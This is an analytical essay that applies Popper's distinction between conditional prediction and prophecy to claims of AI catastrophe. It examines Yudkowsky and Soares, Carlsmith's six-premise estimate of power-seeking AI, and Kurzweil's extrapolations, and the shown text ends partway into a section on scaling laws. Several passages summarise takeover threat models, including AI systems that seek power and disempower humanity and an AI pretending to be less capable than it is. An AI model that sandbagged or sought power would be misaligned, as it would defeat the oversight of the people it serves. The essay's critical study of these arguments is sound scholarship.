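# Conditional prediction and historical prophecy in forecasts of AI catastrophe

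## Popper's distinction between scientific prediction and historical prophecy

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for the view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In his work on politics and history, he distinguished two ways of speaking about the future. Scientists mostly make conditional predictions: if certain conditions hold, a certain result will follow. Prophets of history announce that something will happen without stating any conditions. Popper was thinking mainly of the Marxists of his time, but the distinction is not specific to Marxism. People now make both kinds of statement about artificial intelligence, including the statement that it will destroy humanity.

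### Historicism and its adherents

Popper used "historicism" for the view that social science should foretell the course of history and that politics should follow from those forecasts. Popper (1957), in *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, described an approach that takes historical prediction to be the main aim of the social sciences and assumes that they can achieve it by discovering the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath the course of events. The political part of the definition comes from "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", an address he gave to a congress of philosophers in Amsterdam in 1948, which became chapter 16 of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). On the view he was attacking, once social scientists have foretold a revolution, politicians can only make its arrival less painful, or in Marx's phrase lessen the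 "birthpangs". Popper thought both ideas rested on a belief that "the story of mankind has a plot" and that whoever works out the plot holds the key to the future.

Popper criticized many thinkers on these grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* names Plato, Hegel and Marx as the most important. Plato thought that cities decay through a fixed series of constitutions, from military rule down to dictatorship. Hegel thought that history is the gradual unfolding of reason through conflicts between ideas. Marx thought that changes in the way people produce things drive history, and that capitalism would inevitably give way to communism. The criticism also covers Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill, because they looked for laws that fix the order in which states of society follow one another. In the Amsterdam address, Popper spoke as though Marxism were his only target because,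 he said, he did not want anyone to accuse him of attacking it covertly under another name.

Popper was himself a Marxist for a short time in 1919. In the years that followed, he was appalled to see Austrian Marxists in effect welcome fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

Some Marxists did hold the core of the doctrine Popper called historicism, although Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher much closer to Marx than Popper was, doubted that anyone held the doctrine. Marcuse (1959), in *Historical Laws*, called Popper's use of the word a "strange deviation from usage" and said he had constructed the doctrine from pieces of different theories, making it general enough to include practically anyone who takes history seriously. Marcuse was right about the word, since other scholars mostly use "historicism"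 for explaining an idea or a custom by tracing how it came about. He was partly right about the construction, since Popper admitted to supplying historicists with arguments that, as far as he knew, none of them had ever put forward, so as to have something worth attacking. But Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, found that Popper's definition applied perfectly to the Polish Marxist Adam Schaff, who held that historical prediction is part of the science of history and rests on knowledge of historical laws. The Soviet philosopher Abram Deborin also credited Marx with an "absolutely new science" that could foresee how history would develop.

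### The boiler, the black market and the patient

In Popper's account, the case for historicism starts with an analogy to astronomy. If astronomers can predict solar eclipses precisely and long in advance, social scientists should be able to predict revolutions. By this reasoning, someone in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonian astrologers knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

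Popper replied that eclipses give a misleading picture of what scientists do, because their ordinary predictions are conditional. For example, if the water in a kettle is heated enough, it will boil. A physicist can tell us under what conditions a boiler will explode without knowing whether a particular boiler will. Popper's example from social science is that if goods are scarce, prices are controlled and there is no effective system of punishment, a black market will develop. An economist can assert this without forecasting a black market anywhere.

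The black market is a less clear-cut example than the boiler. Popper introduces its conditions with the words "such as", so the list may be incomplete, and "effective" is vague. If prices are fixed and goods are short but no black market appears, a defender of the generalisation could always say that the punishments must have been effective. The prediction has content only if somebody can judge whether the punishments are effective without first checking whether a black market arose.

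In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of conditional prediction, changes come about "if and only if" certain events happen first. This wording commits the predictor to more than Popper's examples require. Boilers can explode for reasons that nobody has listed, so an engineer who removes the listed conditions has ruled out one way the boiler could explode, but there may be others.

Flat statements about the future can be perfectly good science all the same. Popper's case is a physician who diagnoses scarlet fever and predicts that the patient will develop a rash of a certain kind. No "if" remains in that prediction. The physician reached it from a conditional, which medicine supplies, and a fact about this patient:

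If a patient has scarlet fever, the patient will develop a rash of that kind. This patient has scarlet fever. Therefore this patient will develop a rash of that kind.

Logicians call the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q modus ponens. Because it is valid, the conclusion deserves at least as much trust as the two premises taken together. Anyone who doubts a prediction that a patient will develop a rash can therefore question whether the diagnosis is right or whether the disease produces that rash.

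### Laws, initial conditions and the thread

In *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper gave the same pattern in a fuller form. To explain or predict a particular event is to deduce a statement of it from premises of two sorts. Laws are universal statements, testable on new cases, about what follows whenever given conditions hold. Initial conditions are the particular facts of the case. In symbols, with L for the laws, C for the initial conditions and E for the event:

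L₁, L₂, … and C₁, C₂, … together entail E.

His worked example, which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints in English, is the breaking of a thread. It uses two laws and two initial conditions. The first law is that every thread of a given structure has a characteristic weight and breaks if it has to carry more than that. The second is that the characteristic weight for threads of structure s₁ is one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has structure s₁ and that the weight on it is two pounds. Since two pounds is more than the thread's characteristic weight, it breaks.

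Popper required that the laws have withstood proper tests and that there be independent evidence for the initial conditions, meaning evidence other than the event itself. If our only reason for thinking that the load weighed two pounds is that the thread broke, our argument is circular, and we need to weigh the load. A future event cannot serve as evidence, but forecasters can make a similar mistake by choosing initial conditions because those conditions produce the result they already expect.

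A law must also state the conditions under which it holds. "Planets move in ellipses" is not a law, because it is false of planets close enough together to pull significantly on one another. Popper's corrected version is roughly that if a group of planets moves around a much heavier sun, and the planets are far enough apart for their pull on one another to be negligible, then each traces approximately an ellipse with the sun at one focus.

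Popper thought that practically no sequence of three or more causally connected events follows a single law of nature. When the wind shakes a tree and Newton's apple drops to the ground and bruises, different laws govern the wind pressure, the swing of the branch, the tension in the stalk, gravity, and the chemistry of the damaged fruit. Deriving the end of such a sequence from its beginning requires laws and conditions for every step.

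### Three kinds of forecast

The thread example also illustrates three kinds of forecast. Without the fact about the load, the other premises still imply that if somebody hangs two pounds on this thread, it will break. This is a conditional prediction, a statement that if certain conditions hold, a certain result will follow. If we add the fact about the load, with evidence for it, we can conclude that the thread will break. This is a derived unconditional prediction, a flat statement about the future deduced from a conditional prediction and evidence that its condition holds. A person who says "this thread will break" because of a dream is making a prophecy, a flat statement about the future that is not derived from any tested conditional prediction.

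Popper objected only to prophecy, not to the predictions of a physician, who speaks as flatly as a prophet does. A derived unconditional prediction and a prophecy can have identical wording, so the only way to tell them apart is to ask the speaker for the premises. The outcome does not distinguish them either, since, as Popper allowed, a forecast that comes from a dream may come true by accident.

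Popper himself used the word "prophecy" loosely. In the address he speaks of eclipse "prophecies", though these are clearly derived unconditional predictions. Earlier, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, he had used "prophecy" to mean a warning of an event that we can do nothing to prevent, such as an approaching typhoon. He contrasted this with what he called technological prediction, which tells people how to build a shelter that will withstand the typhoon. A meteorologist's typhoon warning is a prophecy in this practical sense, even though it is a derived prediction in the logical sense. The logical sense is the relevant one for assessing what supports a forecast.

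### Why revolutions are not like eclipses

Popper argued that historicists do not in fact derive their prophecies from conditional scientific predictions, and that no one could derive long-term prophecies about modern society this way. Such prophecies, he argued, follow from conditional predictions only when the system is well isolated, stationary and recurrent, and modern society is none of these.

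Popper supports his contention about practice by arguing that historicists have no tested law to start from. Human history is a single process, so there are no new cases on which to test a generalisation about the whole of it. He remarked that watching one caterpillar develop, however closely, will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Historicists instead have trends, statements that some quantity has moved in one direction over a particular period. Popper thought their central mistake was to treat these as absolute trends, which would continue whatever the conditions.

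Some historians deny that history offers only one case. Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee studied many civilisations, each with a birth, growth and death, much as a biologist studies the life cycle of a species. Popper granted that history sometimes repeats itself in certain respects. Tyrannies arose in ancient Greece and again in modern times, and someone who studies the earlier ones may foresee something of the later ones. But he argued that the circumstances differ so much that nobody has good reason to expect a later case to keep following the course of an earlier one. He also suspected that people who already believe in the cycle will find confirmation almost anywhere.

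The charge that historicists do not derive their prophecies is a little unfair to Mill, who did ask for a derivation. He insisted that no generalisation from history should enter social science until someone had shown that it follows from established laws, meaning the laws of human psychology. Popper conceded that this requirement had some force, and that a trend that someone has reduced to laws can support predictions. He objected that Mill tried to derive the trend from the laws alone. A derivation also needs initial conditions, and if those change, the trend may stop.

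The contention about what is possible depends on three features of the solar system. First, it is well isolated. Immense regions of empty space separate it from other bodies, and hardly anything from outside disturbs it, so an astronomer who has listed the sun, the planets and their moons has listed nearly everything that affects the next century's eclipses. Second, it is stationary, in the sense that the system does not grow or develop even though the planets move. A description of its structure that is correct now will still be correct when the predicted eclipse occurs. Third, it is recurrent. The same arrangements repeat, which has given astronomers many chances to check their predictions.

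Some biological systems come close. An organism's life cycle is predictable if we ignore the slow evolution of its species and treat the species as stationary. Society is much further from this, because an epidemic or a new technology can upset it without warning, it changes its own structure, and the most striking events in its history happen only once. Popper stressed scientific discoveries in particular, which create situations unlike any before them.

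However, the three properties are not strictly necessary for prediction, as one of Popper's own examples shows. Suppose astronomers found that all the planets were slowly moving towards the sun. The solar system would then be neither stationary nor recurrent, and would have a history with a direction. Yet Newtonian physics could explain the drift, given independent evidence that a thin gas fills the space between the planets and slows them down. Popper accepted that anyone with reason to think the gas would stay could use the drift as a basis for prediction. Such a prediction requires tested laws and grounds for believing that the relevant conditions will last. Isolation and a stable structure usually provide those grounds, and recurrence is the usual way of testing the laws. Forecasting without these properties is much harder, but logically possible.

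Popper also never said in the address how long "long-term" is. Nobody objects to predicting a scarlet fever patient's rash, although the patient is hardly an isolated system, because the rash is due within days. The further off an event is, the more conditions have to hold in the meantime, and the more reason the forecaster must give for thinking that they will.

Popper still saw a place for the social sciences. Economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and Popper thought the practical value of such work lay in rules about what people cannot do. He also argued separately that the course of history cannot be foretold, because no one can predict by scientific means what people will come to know. He said explicitly that this argument does not rule out conditional predictions about society.

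### The claim about AI

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. In its broadest form, the claim of AI catastrophe is that a superintelligence will or could destroy humanity, and many who make the claim add that they expect this if alignment fails. Some of them speak without qualification, as nineteenth-century prophets of revolution did, but so does the physician with the scarlet fever patient. Assessing any such claim requires asking whether it is conditional and what supports it.

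## What claims about AI catastrophe assert

People who warn about AI catastrophe make different kinds of claims. Some say what governments should prioritize, and some say only that AI could destroy humanity. Others say it will if somebody builds a certain kind of system, and others give a probability of catastrophe by a certain date. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the rest.

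### Priorities and possibilities

Perhaps the best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, makes no prediction. The non-profit released the single-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as other risks on the scale of whole societies. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

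The main verb is "should be". A signatory takes a position on what the world ought to work on, and the sentence contains no probability, no date and no "if". It presupposes only that AI carries some risk of extinction and that people can reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign, and so can someone who thinks extinction nearly certain on the present course. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that they had signed although they considered the sentence "a severe understatement". (Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001, and Nate Soares is its president.)

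Humanity's survival would not refute a claim about priorities, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake merely because the house never burns down. Critics of the statement have to argue that the risk is negligible, that nobody can reduce it, or that other problems deserve the effort more.

ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* turned the statement into a claim about the size of the risk by telling readers that leading experts had warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signatories listed the two risks together as things to work on, without saying they were equally large. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is much less likely might still give it equal priority, for example because fewer people are working to prevent it. ControlAI prints the original sentence directly underneath, so a careful reader can see the difference.

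In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of "the risk that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". "Could" makes this a claim about possibility, and it may mean either that no law of nature rules the event out or that its chance is high enough to worry about. Few people would dispute the claim in the first sense, and no outcome could disprove it, because an event that never happened may still have been possible. A claim that AI could destroy humanity is much more informative if the speaker adds a probability, or the conditions under which it would happen.

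### The conditional in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The full thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a narrower condition than the title. They assert that literally "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

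The thesis has the same form as Popper's statement about the boiler. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assert that anyone will build a superintelligence, and they think people can still prevent it. They also decline to say when one might arrive. The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI ends the world, but they predict only the ending, and only if people allow such a story to begin. They compare their confidence to our confidence that an ice cube will melt in hot water, although we cannot predict where each molecule will go.

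At one point they use a different antecedent, writing that they do not know when the world ends if people and countries do not change how they handle AI. This implies that the world does end on the present course, which follows from the thesis only if somebody on that course builds a superintelligence with something like current techniques. They could support this extra premise with a generalisation from their introduction, that when something looks possible under the laws of physics, somebody eventually does it, as happened with aircraft, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets.

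If that generalisation had no exceptions, somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and the condition in the book's title would be met. Even then, the thesis might not apply, because people may have developed better techniques and a better understanding by that time. But Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that humanity will choose not to build one. Their precedent is nuclear war, which many people expected in the 1950s. They think it has not happened because people worked hard to avoid it. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, Quirk remarks that those who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the dangers and wrong about humanity's ability to avoid them. They could have been right that a nuclear war would be ruinous even though they were wrong to predict that one would happen.

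### Carlsmith's six premises

A third kind of claim gives an unconditional probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, though Carlsmith reached that figure through a chain of conditionals.

The argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give people power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and its picture of the world is accurate enough to represent what it would gain by having power over people. The table gives his six premises in shortened form. Each probability assumes all the earlier premises are true.

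| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
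| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's probability that all six premises are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that power-seeking AI could cause in ways that do not fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises.

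Carlsmith's 5% is far from "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", partly because his figure allows for the chance that nobody can build an APS system by 2070, or has much reason to. If we assume that his first two premises are true, his remaining numbers multiply to about 10%. That is still far from near-certainty, so Carlsmith must also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what happens once people can build such systems and have reason to.

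They also address different systems and outcomes. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, since it has to beat the best humans at only some tasks. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, and people might survive one. The difference in outcomes makes the disagreement larger, because if human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, its probability cannot be higher than that of the whole category.

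### From the conditional to the flat probability

A standard formula connects the two kinds of claim. Let A be the statement that somebody builds a superintelligence and C the statement that a catastrophe occurs. P(C|A) means the probability of C given that A is true. Then:

P(C) = P(A)P(C|A) + P(not-A)P(C|not-A)

The first term covers catastrophes that happen after somebody builds a superintelligence, and the second covers catastrophes that happen when nobody has built one.

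Suppose two people both put P(C|A) at 0.9 and P(C|not-A) at zero. One thinks superintelligence is distant and puts P(A) at 0.1, while the other thinks it is close and puts P(A) at 0.9. Their probabilities of catastrophe are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Only the first expects humanity to survive, although they agree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

Setting P(C|not-A) to zero is a simplification, because weaker systems might also cause a catastrophe. If both people put it at 0.05 instead, the totals become 0.135 and 0.815. The increase is much larger for the person who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence.

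People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Someone who puts P(A) at 0.9 and P(C|A) at 0.1 arrives at 0.09, as does the first person in the example, but news of a breakthrough in AI research should alarm the first person far more. Someone who gives only the 9% figure has not told us which view they hold.

Reviewers of the book differ in this way. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer accepts the title but bets that no one will successfully build superintelligence, and expects the leading laboratories to produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similar doubts about P(C|A). In his blog post *If Anyone Builds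 It, Everyone Dies*, which shares the book's title, he questions whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities, and suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow the takeover the book describes.

The reviewer in The Argument agrees that superintelligence would certainly be "game over", but only if it forms long-term goals and has no particular wish for people to live happily. The reviewer was unsure before reading the book whether developers could give an AI such a wish, and remained unsure afterwards. In general, adding conditions to A makes a high P(C|A) easier to defend but makes A less likely. We can put a probability of 0.9 into the formula only if the same A appears in every term.

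"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has to be a claim that P(C|A) is very high, because nobody on either side uses "if" as elementary logic does. In elementary logic, "if A then C" counts as true whenever A is false. Take someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, with P(A) at 0.1, and probably harmless, with P(C|A) also at 0.1. The logical conditional is false only if somebody builds a superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Under that reading, this person would have to call the thesis 91% likely to be true.

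### "If anyone builds it" and "if anyone built it now"

It may be true of an untested drug that if doctors gave it to patients today, many would die. It does not follow that many patients will die if doctors ever prescribe it, because doctors normally prescribe a drug only after trials have shown it to be reasonably safe. If they were prescribing it, that would be evidence that the trials went well.

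Claims about superintelligence differ in the same way. "If anyone built it now, everyone would die" is about building it with today's methods and knowledge, while "If anyone builds it, everyone will die" is about building it with whatever developers know at the time. The first claim could be true and the second false if developers build it only once they have good evidence of safety.

Suppose that the risk would be 0.95 if somebody built a superintelligence now, and 0.02 if developers waited for good evidence of safety. If there is an 80% chance that whoever builds it will have waited, the risk given that somebody builds it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.21. If there is only a 20% chance that they will have waited, the risk is about 0.76. It gets closer to 0.95 when competition drives developers to build regardless of the evidence, or when the evidence that reassures them is misleading.

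Yudkowsky and Soares's full thesis is much closer to the claim about building superintelligence now, because it covers only a superintelligence built with techniques and understanding near their 2025 level, whatever the year. Their title makes the broader claim, which requires a further premise, that developers will not wait until they know a great deal more. They support this premise by observing that AI capabilities have grown very fast while research on understanding AI has gone much more slowly, and that companies are racing one another. The Argument adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in an essay that solving alignment is the first step towards a good outcome, but gave no indication there that OpenAI will take this step before it builds a superintelligence.

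All of this is evidence about how companies behave. New laws or a frightening accident could change that behavior without changing what a superintelligence would do. A reviewer for Lawfare wrote that the book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Carlsmith estimated the risk on the course events will actually take. He gave a 35% chance that his fourth premise is false even if the first three are true, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and because developers would have strong reasons to avoid trillions of dollars in damage. He could consistently believe that building a superintelligence tomorrow would be far more dangerous than his overall estimate suggests.

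### "Without solved alignment"

Many people state the condition in terms of alignment. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics education website, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that catastrophe is inevitable if nobody can solve the alignment problem before somebody creates a superintelligence. This is a natural paraphrase, but it changes the claim. We can check a developer's records to find out which techniques it used, but whether it had "solved" alignment is a judgment that depends heavily on who makes it and when.

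The conditional is empty if "unaligned" means "such that it would cause a catastrophe". The claim is then that if someone builds a superintelligence that would cause a catastrophe, it will cause one. This is true by definition, and it would be equally true of any other machine. If someone built a superintelligence and everyone lived, a defender of the claim would conclude that the superintelligence must have been aligned. The vague word "effective" creates the same problem in Popper's example of the black market.

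Carlsmith's definition avoids this. He defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The AI is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. Under this definition, the claim that misalignment leads to catastrophe is substantial and needs an argument. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way of telling faulty objectives from other faults, so some cases will be disputed.

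A speaker can also define the condition so narrowly that nobody could show that it holds. Suppose the claim covers only "true" superintelligence, and a system qualifies only once it can kill everyone and resist correction. In a passage that Quirk quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap of this kind, where developers can test their ideas only before the gap but need them to work after it, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. A defender of the claim could then say that no harmless system had crossed the gap yet, and only a catastrophe would show that one had. Inferring from a catastrophe that the system was a true superintelligence is as circular as inferring the load from the broken thread in Popper's example.

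The word "solved" can cause the opposite problem. In the essay that The Argument quotes, Altman takes solving alignment to mean that "we can robustly guarantee" that AI systems will act towards what humanity collectively really wants over the long term. It is hard to see how anyone could show they had met this standard. If that is the standard, every superintelligence that anyone might build counts as one without solved alignment, so the qualification excludes nothing and the claim is as broad as the book's title.

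Finally, a forecaster can broaden the consequent after the fact. Someone who predicted that everyone would die might later count it as a success if AI systems took over most decisions, or if an accident did a great deal of damage. Carlsmith distinguishes between such outcomes. He equates $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and gives only a 40% chance that failures on that scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. His own term "existential catastrophe" is looser. He notes that if we define it as a large fall in the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we had thought could count as one. If a prediction has no deadline, its defender can also keep asking for more time. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified.

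Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis does fairly well on these points. It does not use the word "aligned", and "everyone, everywhere on Earth" is hard to stretch. But "anything remotely like" lets a defender decide afterwards that some method was too different to count, and the thesis sets no limit on how long the deaths might take.

A more exact wording might run as follows:

If a developer uses 2025 training methods to build an AI system that outscores the best human specialists on at least 90% of the mental tasks on a published list, and lets it act unsupervised on the internet, before independent examiners have shown that they can predict its choices in unfamiliar situations to a published standard of accuracy, then no human will be alive ten years later.

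The examiners' test replaces "solved alignment". The antecedent does not mention harm, so the claim is not true by definition. People could establish every part of the antecedent before they knew the outcome, if somebody had published the list and the standard beforehand. A single survivor after ten years would make the claim false.

This precision has drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are worried about machines that are "genuinely smart", and they might object that a system could master the whole list without being genuinely smart. In that case our survival would refute the wording above but not what they believe. They could fix this by saying, before anyone runs the test, which tasks the list leaves out. They also warn, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it is. Such a system could kill everyone without meeting the condition,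 and the conditional prediction would be true but useless as a warning. Pretending to be more capable is much harder, so a system that reached the required score without cheating would have met that part of the condition.

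## Trends in AI progress and the conditions they depend on

Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, but not when somebody will build one. People who give dates usually get them by extending a trend. They observe that computer chips have been getting faster for decades, or that AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks, and work out the year in which the chips or systems will pass some threshold if they keep improving at the same rate. Sections 27 and 28 of *The Poverty of Historicism* discuss how far we can rely on a trend to predict the future.

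### Explained and absolute trends

Popper classed a statement that a trend exists as a singular historical statement. For example, "The population of this town grew between 1950 and 2000" describes one place over one period. Unlike a law, such a statement covers only what has already happened, so on its own it implies nothing about next year, however long the trend has lasted.

Popper conceded to Mill that a trend explained by laws and initial conditions can support predictions for as long as those conditions last. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, he adds that some of these conditions may themselves be trends, which the forecaster must also explain. His example, taken from Marx, is the accumulation of means of production such as machines and factories, which is unlikely to continue if the population is shrinking fast. A population might shrink for reasons outside economics, perhaps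 even because the industrial environment damages people's bodies, in which case the accumulation would destroy one of its own conditions.

Popper recommended finding the conditions a trend depends on by repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear. He thought historicists could not do this because they believed so firmly in their favourite trend, and he called the poverty of historicism "a poverty of imagination". A forecaster who admits that a war would stop the trend still has to estimate how likely a war is.

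Jordan treated extrapolations as a separate class, between lucky guesses and predictions from laws. A demographer who projects a population assumes that whatever now determines births and deaths will stay much the same, and that assumption is safer for the next five years than for the next fifty. Jordan also pointed out that we learn less from a successful extrapolation than from a successful prediction from a law. The prediction is evidence for the law, but the extrapolation shows only that the trend has continued so far.

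### Kurzweil's law and Modis's S-curves

The boldest extrapolations concern the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that human life as we know it cannot continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds an early version in the historian Henry Adams's work. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had no tested law connecting coal with thought, and no measured rate of progress had become infinite by the end of 2025.

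Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared the Singularity inevitable in 1983. He said nobody could yet predict the technical process that would bring it about, and that this process was "not important". The Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin had similarly said that Marxism could foresee the direction of social change but not its timing. Both men claimed to know the outcome without knowing how it would unfold. That is possible when many processes lead to the same outcome, but it needs an argument. Vinge offered part of one ten years later, when he wrote that people had so much to gain from being first to build superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to do it.

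The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He accepts that any single technology grows exponentially only for a while and then levels off, in an S-curve. But he thinks a new technology with a steeper S-curve always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns and extends it back through brains and living cells to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

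Progress could stop if the next technology arrived late, cost more than anyone would pay, or needed more researchers than there are. Fisher and Severini cite an economic study, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If that is right, the amount of research has to double every 13 years to keep progress at a constant rate. A growing supply of research is then one of the conditions of Moore's law, but it cannot be a condition of Kurzweil's law, because there were no researchers for most of the period his curve covers. Because he puts galaxies, cells and microchips on one curve, no conditions hold throughout it that could explain it. This is very close to what Popper meant by an absolute trend, and Kurzweil has indeed called the Singularity our "destiny".

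Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, is his most persistent critic. Modis argues that everything that grows under competition has a natural limit and so follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The two curves are nearly identical at first. Suppose that 1% of people use some product. If the share doubles every year, it will be 2%, 4% and 8% after one, two and three years. If instead the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year, which gives an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the share will be 2.0%, 3.9% and 7.5%. After six years the difference is large, at 64% versus 39%, but someone with only the first three years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve the product was following.

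Forecasters also could not tell from the curve alone where its ceiling was. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States today at about 92% and still rising. Modis had said that his figure was only notional and that new data could move the curve. But his mistake shows that an S-curve's ceiling reflects the conditions of the years that supplied the data. Internet access later became cheaper and more convenient, partly through smartphones. Internet use cannot exceed 100%, but technology as a whole has no obvious maximum, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it has to get the ceiling from another source.

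Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off, which implies that he accepts they eventually will. Their curves cannot resolve this disagreement because the timing depends on facts about physics, money and research that neither curve includes.

### Historicism and the Singularity

In a 2020 book on the Singularity, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism. He argued that their models could not support their conclusions, and he wanted a more dynamic model of human and cosmic development instead. Fisher and Severini remark that Snooks and Modis therefore share much of the method they criticise. Any model of the whole of history has only one history to fit, so Popper's objection also applies to Snooks's model unless he can derive it from laws that have been tested on smaller systems.

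Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will. They put Vinge, Kurzweil, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in the first group. Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future. Suleyman offers social causes for technological growth, such as demand, falling costs and the incentives of chief executives, but Fisher and Severini read him as also treating "technology" as something that grows by itself. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risk widely known, belongs in the second group. In 2009 he wrote that humanity would be transformed only if present trends continued and superintelligence was technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely to hold, but that neither was guaranteed.

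They conclude that disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about history, and that people's answers are "not liable to scientific proof". This fits a forecast that runs from the Big Bang to the 2040s, but it fits less well when a forecaster predicts how long a task AI systems will complete by next year, because people can check that prediction next year.

Silverman's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* uses Popper's practical distinction between prophecy, such as a typhoon warning, and technological prediction, such as a plan for a shelter. Silverman argues that speculation about the Singularity lies on the border between the two. It resembles technological prediction because it concerns something engineers would build, but that thing is supposed to exceed human understanding. This explains well why the subject is awkward, but it leaves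 open whether any given date for the Singularity follows from tested premises, which forecasts about engineering can lack as easily as forecasts about the weather.

### What scaling laws hold fixed

Neural scaling laws have a much better claim to the name "law". They relate the size of an AI model and the amount of data its developers train it on to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A common form is:

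L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training many models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the data became. If α is 0.3, which is near published estimates, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half as much loss from the second term, since 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5. Each further halving takes another tenfold increase in parameters.

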